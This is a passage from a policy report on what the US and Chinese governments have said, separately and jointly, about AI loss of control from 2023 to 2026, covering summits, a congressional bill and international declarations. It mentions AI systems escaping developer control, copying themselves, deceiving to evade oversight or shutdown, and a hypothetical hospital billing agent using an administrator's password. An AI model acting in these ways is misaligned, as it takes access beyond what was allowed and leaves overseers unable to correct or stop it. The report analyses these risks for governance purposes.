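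The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories acknowledged that writing the measures into law might one day make sense. Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility". Domestic politics gave Trump a reason to be seen acting. Midterm elections were five weeks away, and 卢 cited a September poll in which half of respondents feared that AI might eventually cause human extinction.

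#### The task force and the Shenzhen speech

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its task is to coordinate federal efforts "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests. Nothing in that purpose refers to controlling the technology. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent.

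The intelligence chief's appointment is weak evidence of concern about loss of control, because he would be as well placed to track Chinese progress or the theft of American models as to learn of a model escaping in another country. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and Trump can redirect or dissolve it at any time.

By November Trump had stopped talking about hoaxes, at least for the moment. CBS's *60 Minutes* asked him whether the country should accept AI's risks to stay ahead of China, and he replied that the risks were manageable. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, but he objected to any regulation that would drop the country to "a deep second position" in the race with China. He claimed that Beijing imposed no comparable limits. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) also reported that he was open to working with Democrats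 on safeguards, though it was unclear how far he would go.

Trump was wrong about China in general, because its regulators require safety assessments before release. But those assessments do not cover loss of control, so he was closer to the truth on that risk. An American president who knew this might see a reason to press Beijing on it.

At the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation while Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). They had disagreed in the same way at the White House in September.

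Over those ten weeks, Trump went from describing the danger as invented to describing it as manageable, but his opposition to strict rules and his wish to stay ahead of China hardly changed. A joint statement with China that described the risk of losing control of AI but imposed no duties would have directly contradicted his September posts. It would be compatible with what he said in November, although he has given no sign of wanting one.

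### What Congress has written

The plainest federal language on losing control of AI is in a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the White House accord. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Biden had used. Developers would have to take part and hand over information about their models on request. Those that deployed a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

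The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system behaves contrary to its instructions or programming, departs from the rules its designers or operators set, or changes its safety constraints without authorisation. It also covers a system that operates beyond human control or undermines attempts to oversee it or shut it down. This is much broader than what this report means by loss of control. The hospital's billing agent would have met the bill's definition as soon as it used the administrator's password, even though technicians could still have switched it off at that point. A chatbot that ignored a request to keep its answer short might also meet it.

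A broad definition suits the bill because testers want to hear about small departures before a large one. It would work less well in a diplomatic text, because Chinese and American officials could agree that scenarios that meet it occur every day and still disagree about whether any of them is dangerous. The senators address severity in a separate definition of "artificial superintelligence", which covers a system that might get around human control and endanger humanity. They ask the Energy Department for options to prevent or manage it, including nationalisation. If Congress also adopted Trump's new name for AI, "super intelligence" would have two meanings in American law.

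The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee, which had not voted on it by the end of 2025. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it before then. The bill shows that a Republican close to Trump's voters can sponsor legislation that uses the phrase "loss of control". Earlier bipartisan work had avoided the phrase. Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues proposed a framework for "extreme" AI risks in April 2024, but it covered only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats.

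Congress has found it easier to legislate about weapons. The defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, which Biden signed in December 2024, makes it US policy that AI must not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The following year's act, which Trump signed, requires a Pentagon committee to study advanced AI, including systems that might match people across most tasks. Neither act creates a general duty to keep civilian models under control.

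California's SB 53 counts a frontier model "evading the control" of its developer or user as a catastrophic risk if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. California cannot represent the United States in talks with China, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy. But SB 53 already requires the largest American developers to write safety frameworks with that definition in mind.

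### What outlasted the change of president

The requirement for a human in nuclear decisions has the firmest legal basis because it is in a statute, which no president can revoke alone. Biden's officials had also issued a framework with the 2024 memorandum that forbade agencies to use AI in ways that removed people from such decisions. This part of American policy is the closest to the wording of a promise about weapons and the least relevant to the escape of a research model.

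Research on controlling AI also continued under Trump, with a new justification. Biden's officials wanted to know whether models could evade oversight, while Trump's want systems that soldiers can rely on, but the same experiment might serve both aims. The testing institute also continued under its new name, with instructions to put misuse first. A future director could add autonomous behaviour back to its priorities without asking Congress.

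In 2023 the companies promised Biden they would test whether models could copy themselves, and in 2026 they promised Trump they would stop models from entering systems in unintended ways. Both promises concern the AI system's own behaviour, and both presidents left them voluntary. The compulsory reporting and the phrase about evading human control through deception have disappeared, and no Trump order has replaced either.

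Almost everything else depends on Trump. He could abandon the name "SI", the task force or his tolerance of guardrails in a post, and his successor could do the same in January 2029. The accord's language therefore looks like a more durable basis for a joint acknowledgment than any presidential remark, since it treats a model that goes where it shouldn't as a fault for engineers to fix. Trump has signed a text about that fault, but he would have to endorse what he has called a hoax to sign one about AI taking over the world.

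## What the two governments have told each other about AI, 2023 to 2026

On 15 November 2023 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments should talk about AI. Officials have since held talks in Geneva and New York, and the two countries' presidents have discussed AI in Lima, Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. The record consists mostly of lists, interviews and each government's own readouts of the meetings, so the statements that appear in both governments' accounts matter most.

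### Woodside and Geneva

According to the White House readout of the Woodside meeting, the two presidents "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through government talks. The Chinese government listed an intergovernmental dialogue on AI among the results of the meeting, but it gave no reason for the dialogue and did not mention the risks.

The American wording is also ambiguous, because the risks "of" advanced systems could be what the systems do by themselves or what people do with them. Biden told reporters afterwards that experts would discuss "risk and safety issues", which could mean either. Before the meeting, the *South China Morning Post* had reported that the presidents would pledge not to let AI control nuclear warheads, but they announced no such pledge.

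American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council staff and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. China sent Yang Tao, the foreign ministry's director-general for North America and Oceania, with officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration.

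American officials later complained that Beijing had relied on diplomats who could not discuss the technology in depth. That may have been true of Yang, but the Cyberspace Administration had reason to know the subject. Four months after the talks, its standards committee published the first Chinese framework to mention AI escaping human control.

China complained about the agenda. The Americans wanted to discuss risk and had told reporters beforehand that US measures to protect technology were not open to negotiation. The Chinese delegation wanted to discuss those measures, especially chip export controls, and Beijing's statement after the talks objected to American "restrictions and suppression" in AI. The White House called the talks candid and constructive, but said the United States had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China.

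Misuse was therefore the only specific danger in the American statement. According to the summary 卢 gave two years later, the Chinese side recorded a discussion of "technological risks" and global governance. These accounts don't show whether either delegation raised loss of control. In August 2024 officials spoke of holding a second round at an appropriate time, but none took place before Biden left office.

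### The nuclear sentence at Lima

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the only sentence about human control that has appeared in matching form in both governments' accounts of a meeting between their presidents.

American officials had wanted something like it for a while. The United States, Britain and France had committed in 2022 to human control over such decisions, and on 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. Beijing had reasons to hold back. It has long resisted nuclear arms talks with the United States, which has many more warheads, and in July 2024 it suspended arms control consultations to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

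Neither government has published the drafting history, so any explanation of why Beijing changed its mind is an inference. The sentence required little of China. It set no limit on warheads and provided for no inspections, and the Chinese leadership, which keeps its nuclear forces under tight central command, probably intended to keep humans in charge anyway. The American negotiators may also have accepted some Chinese wording in exchange. Both readouts include a promise to "promote AI for good for all", which sounds much more like Chinese diplomacy than American.

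The two readouts match closely. In both, the presidents affirm the need to address the risks of AI systems, agree on human control of nuclear use, and stress that they should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Chinese for the nuclear sentence, which 卢 repeats almost word for word, is 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定. It can mean either that humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, as in the English, or that the two countries uphold an existing decision that humans control the use of such weapons. The practical difference is small, but the second reading concerns a policy rather than each order to fire.

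Neither version of the sentence mentions AI, although the surrounding sentences make clear that AI is the subject. A president could also keep the promise while relying entirely on an AI system for warning of incoming enemy missiles.

The general sentence about addressing the risks of AI systems and improving AI safety is more useful for the wider danger, because it covers civilian models as well as weapons and both presidents accepted it. But it leaves open what the systems might do. Chinese state television seems to have considered it less important, since the summary of the Lima meeting in 卢 includes the nuclear and military sentences but omits this one.

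### Talks resume under Trump

The two governments hardly discussed AI during Trump's first year back in office. After he met Xi in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, the Chinese readout listed AI among the promising fields for cooperation, along with fighting money laundering and infectious diseases.

According to 卢, Trump and Xi had a "constructive" exchange on AI at the Beijing summit in May 2026 and agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue. Biden and Xi had also agreed to such a dialogue two and a half years earlier.

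In July, Reuters reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side in the talks in September. Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the agency that a first meeting was unlikely to solve any major problem and might try to settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), which relayed the report, also described two disputes surrounding the talks, both about what people in the other country might do with a model. The Trump administration had recently pressed Anthropic to disable two of its Claude models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, and was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

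Bessent met He Lifeng, the vice-premier who handles trade, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York on 20 September. Bessent called the talks successful and said they had focused on trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026).

Four days later He Yadong, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry, said the two sides had held their "first dialogue on AI" under the trade consultations. They had already discussed AI in Geneva, outside those consultations. As quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), he listed tariff cuts, a trade council, an investment council and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement among the topics of the consultations. He did not describe the content of the AI dialogue.

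Diplomats and national security officials ran the talks in 2024, but by 2026 Bessent and He Lifeng, who negotiate over tariffs, were in charge. The two men meet often and can speak for their leaders, which are advantages. But trade negotiators may come to treat a warning about AI as something to exchange for concessions, and they are unlikely to know how a model might get out of its developer's computers.

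There is one hint that loss of control came up in New York. According to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026), a Chinese-language newspaper article on Bessent's remarks, the planned dialogue and hotline were meant to produce consensus on major AI risks such as 失控智能體, "out-of-control agents". That is very close to loss of control as the term is used in this report. However, the phrase is the newspaper's paraphrase, and neither government used similar words in the AI items it published at the end of that week.

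### The two Washington lists

Trump and Xi talked for about 90 minutes in the Oval Office on 24 September. By the next morning, only China had published a readout. In it, Xi says that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI and not guard against each other, and that AI "must be kept under human control". Trump replies that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should keep talking about it.

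That sentence is graver than anything in Trump's post of the same morning, and it comes only from Beijing. The Chinese version, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), also has Trump call the technology 人工智能, "artificial intelligence", although he was publicly calling it "super intelligence" by then. The drafters probably put his remarks into their own vocabulary, at least on that point.

The White House published its list of results late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own on 26 September. ChinaTechNews quoted the AI items from both lists, and they differ little when compared line by line.

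| Point | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next round | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
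| Incidents | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The difference in dates matters because it would let the White House count an earlier meeting as the next round, which the State Council's wording would not allow.

The name caused more trouble because the White House claimed that Xi had agreed to it, a claim that CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also reported. Asked about the name on 26 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that Beijing took the American position seriously and respected the American wording. The reply, in the ministry's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), added that the technology was still developing and that all parties could discuss the matter further and "seek consensus". That phrase implies that the two governments had not yet agreed, so the reply reads as a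 courteous refusal that avoided calling the White House's claim false.

Observers disagreed about how much the lists achieved. The Chinese state television programme in 卢 called the incident channel an important breakthrough that turned May's agreement in principle into a regular mechanism. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), found no major breakthroughs at the summit and said the one-page Chinese statement gave little detail. It also quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who thought the focus on working-level contact and crisis management could make the relationship more durable.

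Wang's point is fair, because Biden and Xi never set up a channel for AI incidents. But the Washington lists use weaker language about risk than the Lima readouts. In 2024 the presidents affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems, while in 2026 the two governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits.

### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent explained the dialogue's purpose more fully in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

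The phrase about human judgment is close to Xi's call for human control, and it applies to AI as a whole, not only to weapons. Bessent was speaking from a prepared text, so the wording was presumably deliberate, but like Xi he described only a goal.

Bessent's mention of testing could matter more, because developers would hope to discover before release if a model copies itself or resists being shut down. He did not say what the tests should look for, and American and Chinese testers could usefully compare results on hacking or weapons without addressing either behaviour. He also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, whose approaches would not always converge.

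### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and three different versions of what they agreed on AI followed within about a day.

In China's account, which Xinhua published in English and, at greater length, in Chinese as *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), the two presidents agreed on nothing specific to AI, and only Xi called for human control. Trump asked for more cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence". Beijing was now willing to print the American name for AI, 超级智能 (super intelligence), when reporting Trump's words, while Xi still said 人工智能 (artificial intelligence) in the same article. Listed with farm products and energy, super intelligence sounds like something to trade, and Trump's remarks in this account do not mention any danger from it.

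Trump told the American broadcaster NBC on the day of the meeting that he and Xi had talked about SI and that "we think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails". He added that "we didn't get into the definition". These quotations come from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The article converts sums of money into yen, so Trump's words may have been translated into Japanese and back into English, and readers should not rely on the exact phrasing.

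At most, Trump and Xi agreed that some limit would be desirable, without discussing what it would limit. A minimum guardrail could be a rule against selling hacking tools or a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Trump's opposition to strong regulation, which he repeated to the Asia-Pacific leaders that day, is compatible with only a very weak guardrail.

The third version comes from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November about the understanding on military decisions. He counted it among the major achievements of Trump's trip and said competition between the two countries would not affect it. According to AsiaOne, the agreement also required "other safeguards", which Bessent is not reported to have listed.

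Trump spoke about SI in general and said that he and Xi had left the content of the guardrails undefined. Bessent described a definite promise, but only about armed force. Neither man is on record as saying that the guardrails are the rule about military decisions that Bessent described.

His promise is broader than the Lima sentence because it covers conventional operations as well as nuclear weapons. It is also weaker, because he promised that a human would be "involved", while the presidents at Lima spoke of human control. An officer who approves whatever target list the software produces is involved in the decision but may have very little control over it.

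Xinhua's accounts mention neither Trump's guardrails nor Bessent's promise. The more likely explanation seems to be that the presidents discussed the idea loosely and Bessent reported it as firmer than it was. Beijing may instead have accepted the principle but preferred not to publicize a restriction on its armed forces. However, Chinese officials published the nuclear sentence as soon as Xi had accepted it at Lima, and they could have done the same here.

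### The missing November round

Both governments had announced another round of the AI dialogue for that month, but it is unclear whether it took place. According to Sing Tao Daily, Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen. On 10 November he said he expected the summit there to advance the dialogue. The Xinhua accounts do not mention a separate session on AI. On 24 November, five days after the summit, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an opinion piece for the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described the next round as due in November.

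Officials may have met without saying so publicly. The presidents' own conversation may also have counted as the exchange, since He Lifeng sat in on it and the two governments had already included a dialogue on AI in a trade meeting in September. Or the round may have been postponed, perhaps to the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If it did take place, Bessent and He Lifeng are the most likely to have led it, since they had met on AI in New York, but neither government is reported to have named a leader.

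There is no official agenda to show whether loss of control was a topic. The best evidence of what Chinese negotiators had in mind is *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an early October commentary by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. Chinese officials have often used the account to signal their position in trade disputes. The commentary cited a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, who said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November.

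The commentary then proposed three subjects. The first was a shared scale of AI risks. The two sides would have to decide what counts as a major risk and "which model behaviours amount to serious loss of control (*shikong*)". Here *shikong* clearly refers to the AI system's own conduct, which is rare in Chinese writing about relations with Washington.

The second was reporting incidents, including when a model goes out of control or escapes. The commentator wanted the governments to settle which incidents they must report, how quickly, what information they must share and what happens if one of them fails to report. The third was a wider discussion that included more countries and in which China participated fully.

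To work through the first of these subjects, officials would have had to jointly describe in writing what an AI system does when it is out of control. But these were a commentator's suggestions, and no official has publicly adopted them. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator interviewed for the account, expected federal cooperation to be slow and thought his state could try things first.

Abiri argued that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because a channel for incidents is useful only after something has gone wrong. Testing is part of that, and Bessent had offered to exchange practices on it, but an exchange would not oblige any developer to follow them.

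### The four questions, text by text

In the table, "implied" means that a reader could infer the point but the government could truthfully deny having made it.

| Text | One text or two? | AI's own behaviour as the cause? | Beyond weapons? | Catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside readouts, November 2023 | Two, and only the American one mentions risk | Unclear: "risks of advanced AI systems" | Yes | No |
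| Geneva statements, May 2024 | Two, with different complaints | No; the American one names misuse | Yes | No |
| Lima, sentence on AI risks, November 2024 | Two, nearly identical | Unclear: "risks of AI systems" | Yes | No |
| Lima, nuclear sentence, November 2024 | Two, nearly identical | No | No | Implied by the subject |
| Beijing, Chinese summary, May 2026 | One side's account | No | Yes | No |
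| Washington, Chinese readout, 24 September 2026 | One side's account | Implied by "human control", but the named danger is misuse | Yes | No |
| Washington lists, 25 and 26 September 2026 | Two, nearly identical except for SI and AI | No | Yes | No |
| Bessent's speech, 10 November 2026 | One side's account | Implied by "human judgment" | Yes | No, only "serious incidents" |
| Shenzhen, Xinhua's accounts, 19 November 2026 | One side's account | Implied by "human control" | Yes | No |
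| Trump on "minimum guardrails", 19 November 2026 | One side's account | No | Yes | No |
| Bessent on military decisions, 20 November 2026 | One side's account | No; it limits what commanders may delegate | No | No |

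## International texts on AI control that both governments accepted

Two weeks before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, the United States and China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which lists problems with control among the risks of AI and says the harm could be catastrophic. Twenty-six other countries and the European Union also endorsed it. The US and Chinese governments have since accepted at least eight more international texts on AI, none of which goes as far.

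### The Bletchley Declaration

The declaration came from the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, and Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, both spoke at the opening.

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) identifies two ways frontier AI may create substantial risks: intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It also notes the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

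The clause lists "issues of control" as an alternative to misuse, so the phrase can't mean criminal use of AI. The reference to "alignment with human intent" shows that the clause is about misalignment that leads to trouble with control. But the wording is mild, and it would cover the hospital's billing agent both while technicians could still shut it down and after they no longer could. The word "catastrophic" appears in a sentence about the models' capabilities in general, so a government could claim that it had only deliberate catastrophes in mind. That reading would be strained, because the sentence includes the words "either deliberate or unintentional".

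The Bletchley Declaration therefore meets both conditions for a joint acknowledgment, because it attributes a danger to the AI system's own behaviour and both governments endorsed it. The United States and China have already acknowledged loss of control together once, though in soft language and alongside other countries.

Endorsement required very little of governments, none of which had to test a model, pass a law or report an incident. They resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation to identify and understand the risks of frontier AI and "as appropriate act". They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding, which led to an international scientific report. They also agreed to write their own risk-based policies, which could differ between countries, and to meet again in 2024. The governments placed the most responsibility on developers, whom they encouraged to be open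 about their plans for preventing "misuse and issues of control".

The countries did not sign the Bletchley Declaration. The British list of endorsers is headed "The countries represented were", and the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that the countries attending "agreed to" the declaration.

The agreement between the United States and China did not extend to testing. On the second day of the summit, which Britain had limited to a smaller group, ten governments and the European Union joined companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic in a statement on testing models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the United States among the participants, but not China or any Chinese company.

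### Three texts at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI on 21 March 2024. The United States led the drafting. China was not named as a sponsor on the 11 March draft, but had become one by the time of adoption, along with 122 other countries, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024).

The UN General Assembly's draft resolution *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) is mostly about using AI for economic and social development, and it covers only civilian systems. It promotes "human oversight", but its example is the review of automated decisions, which would help somebody wrongly refused a loan by a computer but not a developer whose model had escaped. The risks it describes come from the "improper or malicious" design and use of AI, and its closest reference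 to loss of control is a mention of accidents.

Linda Thomas-Greenfield, then the American ambassador, told the Assembly that its members had chosen "to govern artificial intelligence rather than let it govern us", which is more pointed than anything in the resolution.

China led the second resolution, on helping poorer countries build up their AI skills and infrastructure. The Assembly adopted it on 1 July 2024 with American support (Fortune, 2024). *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024) states that improper or malicious AI "could pose potential risks and challenges". This wording closely follows the American resolution but omits its list of harms, which had included accidents.

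The Chinese-led resolution does not mention human oversight or human control, which is odd because Xi had made human control a principle of his Global AI Governance Initiative nine months earlier. The Chinese diplomats who led the drafting included other priorities, such as a call for a "non-discriminatory business environment", which reads like a complaint about American export controls. They may have judged that developing countries, whose support they wanted, cared more about access to AI than about losing control of it.

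The *Global Digital Compact* followed in September 2024 as an annex to a broader UN agreement, the Pact for the Future. Of the three UN texts, it contains the most on control. In it, governments recognise "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known" and the need to "ensure human oversight of technology". They also commit to promoting "robust human oversight" of AI systems. Like Xi's and Bessent's phrases about human control and human judgment, these describe only a goal. The Compact also covers only civilian technology. It provided for a UN scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance.

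The Assembly adopted all three texts by consensus. DW reported a "unanimous vote" on the first, but the UN General Assembly's record shows that there was no vote. Joining a consensus is weaker evidence of a country's position than voting in favor. China's sponsorship of the American-led resolution is better evidence, because China had to ask to be listed as a sponsor.

The need for consensus also affects the wording. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, found that the Compact's language on human rights became vaguer between the first draft and the fourth revision, and that reaching consensus was the biggest difficulty. A plain sentence about AI escaping control would also have needed consensus among 193 governments.

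### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The summits that followed Bletchley did not repeat its success in getting both governments to accept language on control.

In Seoul, in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union endorsed a statement that described the danger far more exactly. It said that "severe risks" could arise from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without their permission. The United States endorsed the statement, which has the most precise intergovernmental wording on loss of control. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not endorse it. This does not prove that China disputed the description, because it may have objected to something else in the text or to joining the countries that endorsed it.

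The positions were reversed in Paris in February 2025, when about 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, while Britain and the United States, under the Trump administration, refused. The statement does not mention losing control of AI, but it commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their part in advancing cooperation on AI safety.

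The United States and China both endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, along with more than 80 other governments. The declaration calls for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and relies on voluntary measures. It does not mention human control or catastrophe. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI, but his government still endorsed the declaration. The Trump administration is evidently willing to accept a multilateral text on AI if it objects to nothing in it.

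### The military summits

A separate series of meetings, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), began in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed a call to action there that referred to "human oversight of the use of AI systems". At the second meeting, in Seoul in September 2024, a similar number, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "blueprint" with stronger language on human judgment and control over the use of force. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

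The UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (December 2024) stresses the "responsible application" of military AI, which again concerns how armed forces use their systems.

None of these texts directly addresses a civilian model that escapes its developer's control, but they show that China can refuse to join a large group and still accept a narrower statement with the United States alone. Two months after China declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint, Xi agreed with Biden in Lima that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons.

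### APEC's English and Chinese texts

The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) has produced most of the AI texts that both governments accepted under Trump. Its 21 members decide by consensus, and their commitments are voluntary.

At their summit in South Korea, which ended on 1 November 2025, APEC's leaders adopted a five-year AI initiative alongside a general declaration (Hairsine, 2025, *APEC summit adopts declarations on AI and demographic change*). The initiative, published by APEC, is about growth, training and investment in data centres and power supplies. It encourages "security, accessibility, trustworthiness and reliability", and acknowledges that members have different AI policies. It uses "human-centered" only for policy on the workforce, education and training.

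China chaired APEC in 2026 and so had more influence over the drafts. APEC's digital and AI ministers met in Chengdu on 23 July and adopted a statement on empowering the region with digital technology, according to Xinhua's *APEC ministerial meeting adopts Chengdu Statement on digital technologies, AI* (2026). A high-level forum there issued another statement the next day. In the bilingual text from APEC (2026), the first heading in English is "Promote the secure development and deployment of AI". The Chinese heading uses *anquan*, which can mean either "safe" or "secure". A Chinese official could read the paragraph as a commitment to safety in general, including keeping systems under control, while an American official could read it as being about hacking. The rest of the paragraph, on reliable infrastructure and data flows, fits the American reading better.

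The English and Chinese versions of the leaders' text from Shenzhen have a larger discrepancy. The English version, from APEC (2026), encourages members to address leaks of data, online fraud and the "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies". In Xinhua's Chinese text, the last item is the deliberate misuse of 人工智能和其他新兴技术, "artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies". Two days before the text was adopted, Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired APEC's senior officials, said that members had reached an "important consensus" on AI and were focused on its safe deployment, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026).

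The Chinese text names AI as a source of risk, but the English text uses "AI" only in the title of the 2025 initiative. The American name change may be one reason, since "digital and emerging technologies" let the drafters avoid choosing between "AI" and "SI". However, nobody involved has said so, and UN diplomats were using the same phrase before Trump changed the name. Both versions concern deliberate misuse, not AI acting by itself.

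All 21 members took part and adopted the document (Singh, 2026, *Shenzhen APEC*). They called it an "Outlook" instead of the customary "Declaration" (Lianhe Zaobao, 2026, *APEC联合宣言一改惯例改称《展望》 重申维护供应链韧性*). Neither the Outlook nor APEC's earlier declarations were binding, though the new name sounds weaker.

### The record, text by text

The table gives the wording in each text that is closest to human control or loss of control. The last three columns describe the text itself, whether or not both governments accepted it.

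| Text | Accepted by | Closest wording | One text or two? | AI's own behaviour as the cause? | Beyond weapons? | Catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, February 2023 | Both | "human oversight of the use of AI systems" | One | No | No | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Both | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | One | Yes, mildly | Yes | Yes: "serious, even catastrophic" |
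| US-led UN resolution, March 2024 | Both, by consensus; China co-sponsored | "promoting human oversight" | One | No | Yes, civilian only | No |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | US only | "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" | One, without China | Yes | Yes | Nearly: "severe risks" |
| China-led UN resolution, July 2024 | Both, by consensus | None | One | No | Yes, civilian only | No |
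| REAIM blueprint, September 2024 | US only | "human judgement and control over the use of force" | One, without China | No | No | No |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Both, by consensus | "robust human oversight of artificial intelligence systems" | One | Implied at most | Yes, civilian only | No |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | China only | None | One, without the US | No | Yes | No |
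| APEC AI Initiative, November 2025 | Both, by consensus | None | One | No | Yes | No |
| REAIM document, February 2026 | Neither | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Both | "secure, trustworthy and robust" | One | No | Yes | No |
| APEC forum statement, Chengdu, July 2026 | Both, by consensus | "AI development that prioritizes security" | One, with an ambiguity in Chinese | No | Yes | No |
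| APEC Shenzhen Outlook, November 2026 | Both, by consensus | "deliberate misuse" | One, but only the Chinese names AI as a risk | No; it names misuse | Yes | No |

Of the texts both governments accepted, only the Bletchley Declaration meets the criteria for both cause and severity. It is over three years old, and of the two leaders whose governments endorsed it, only Xi Jinping is still in office.

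### Whether Bletchley is still an American position

A political declaration has no withdrawal procedure. The American endorsement remains on the British list, and Trump's officials do not appear to have repudiated it by name. The United States still formally endorses the Bletchley Declaration, but this means little because an administration can drop a political commitment by ignoring it.

Much of what the Trump administration did in 2025 suggests that it had abandoned the Bletchley Declaration. Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and the United States refused to sign a statement that praised Bletchley. The administration also removed the word "safety" from the name of the AI Safety Institute, which Harris had announced during the Bletchley summit. US support for the UN texts also seems doubtful. All three tie AI to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals,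 and in March 2025 an American diplomat told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects and denounces" the agenda that contains those goals.

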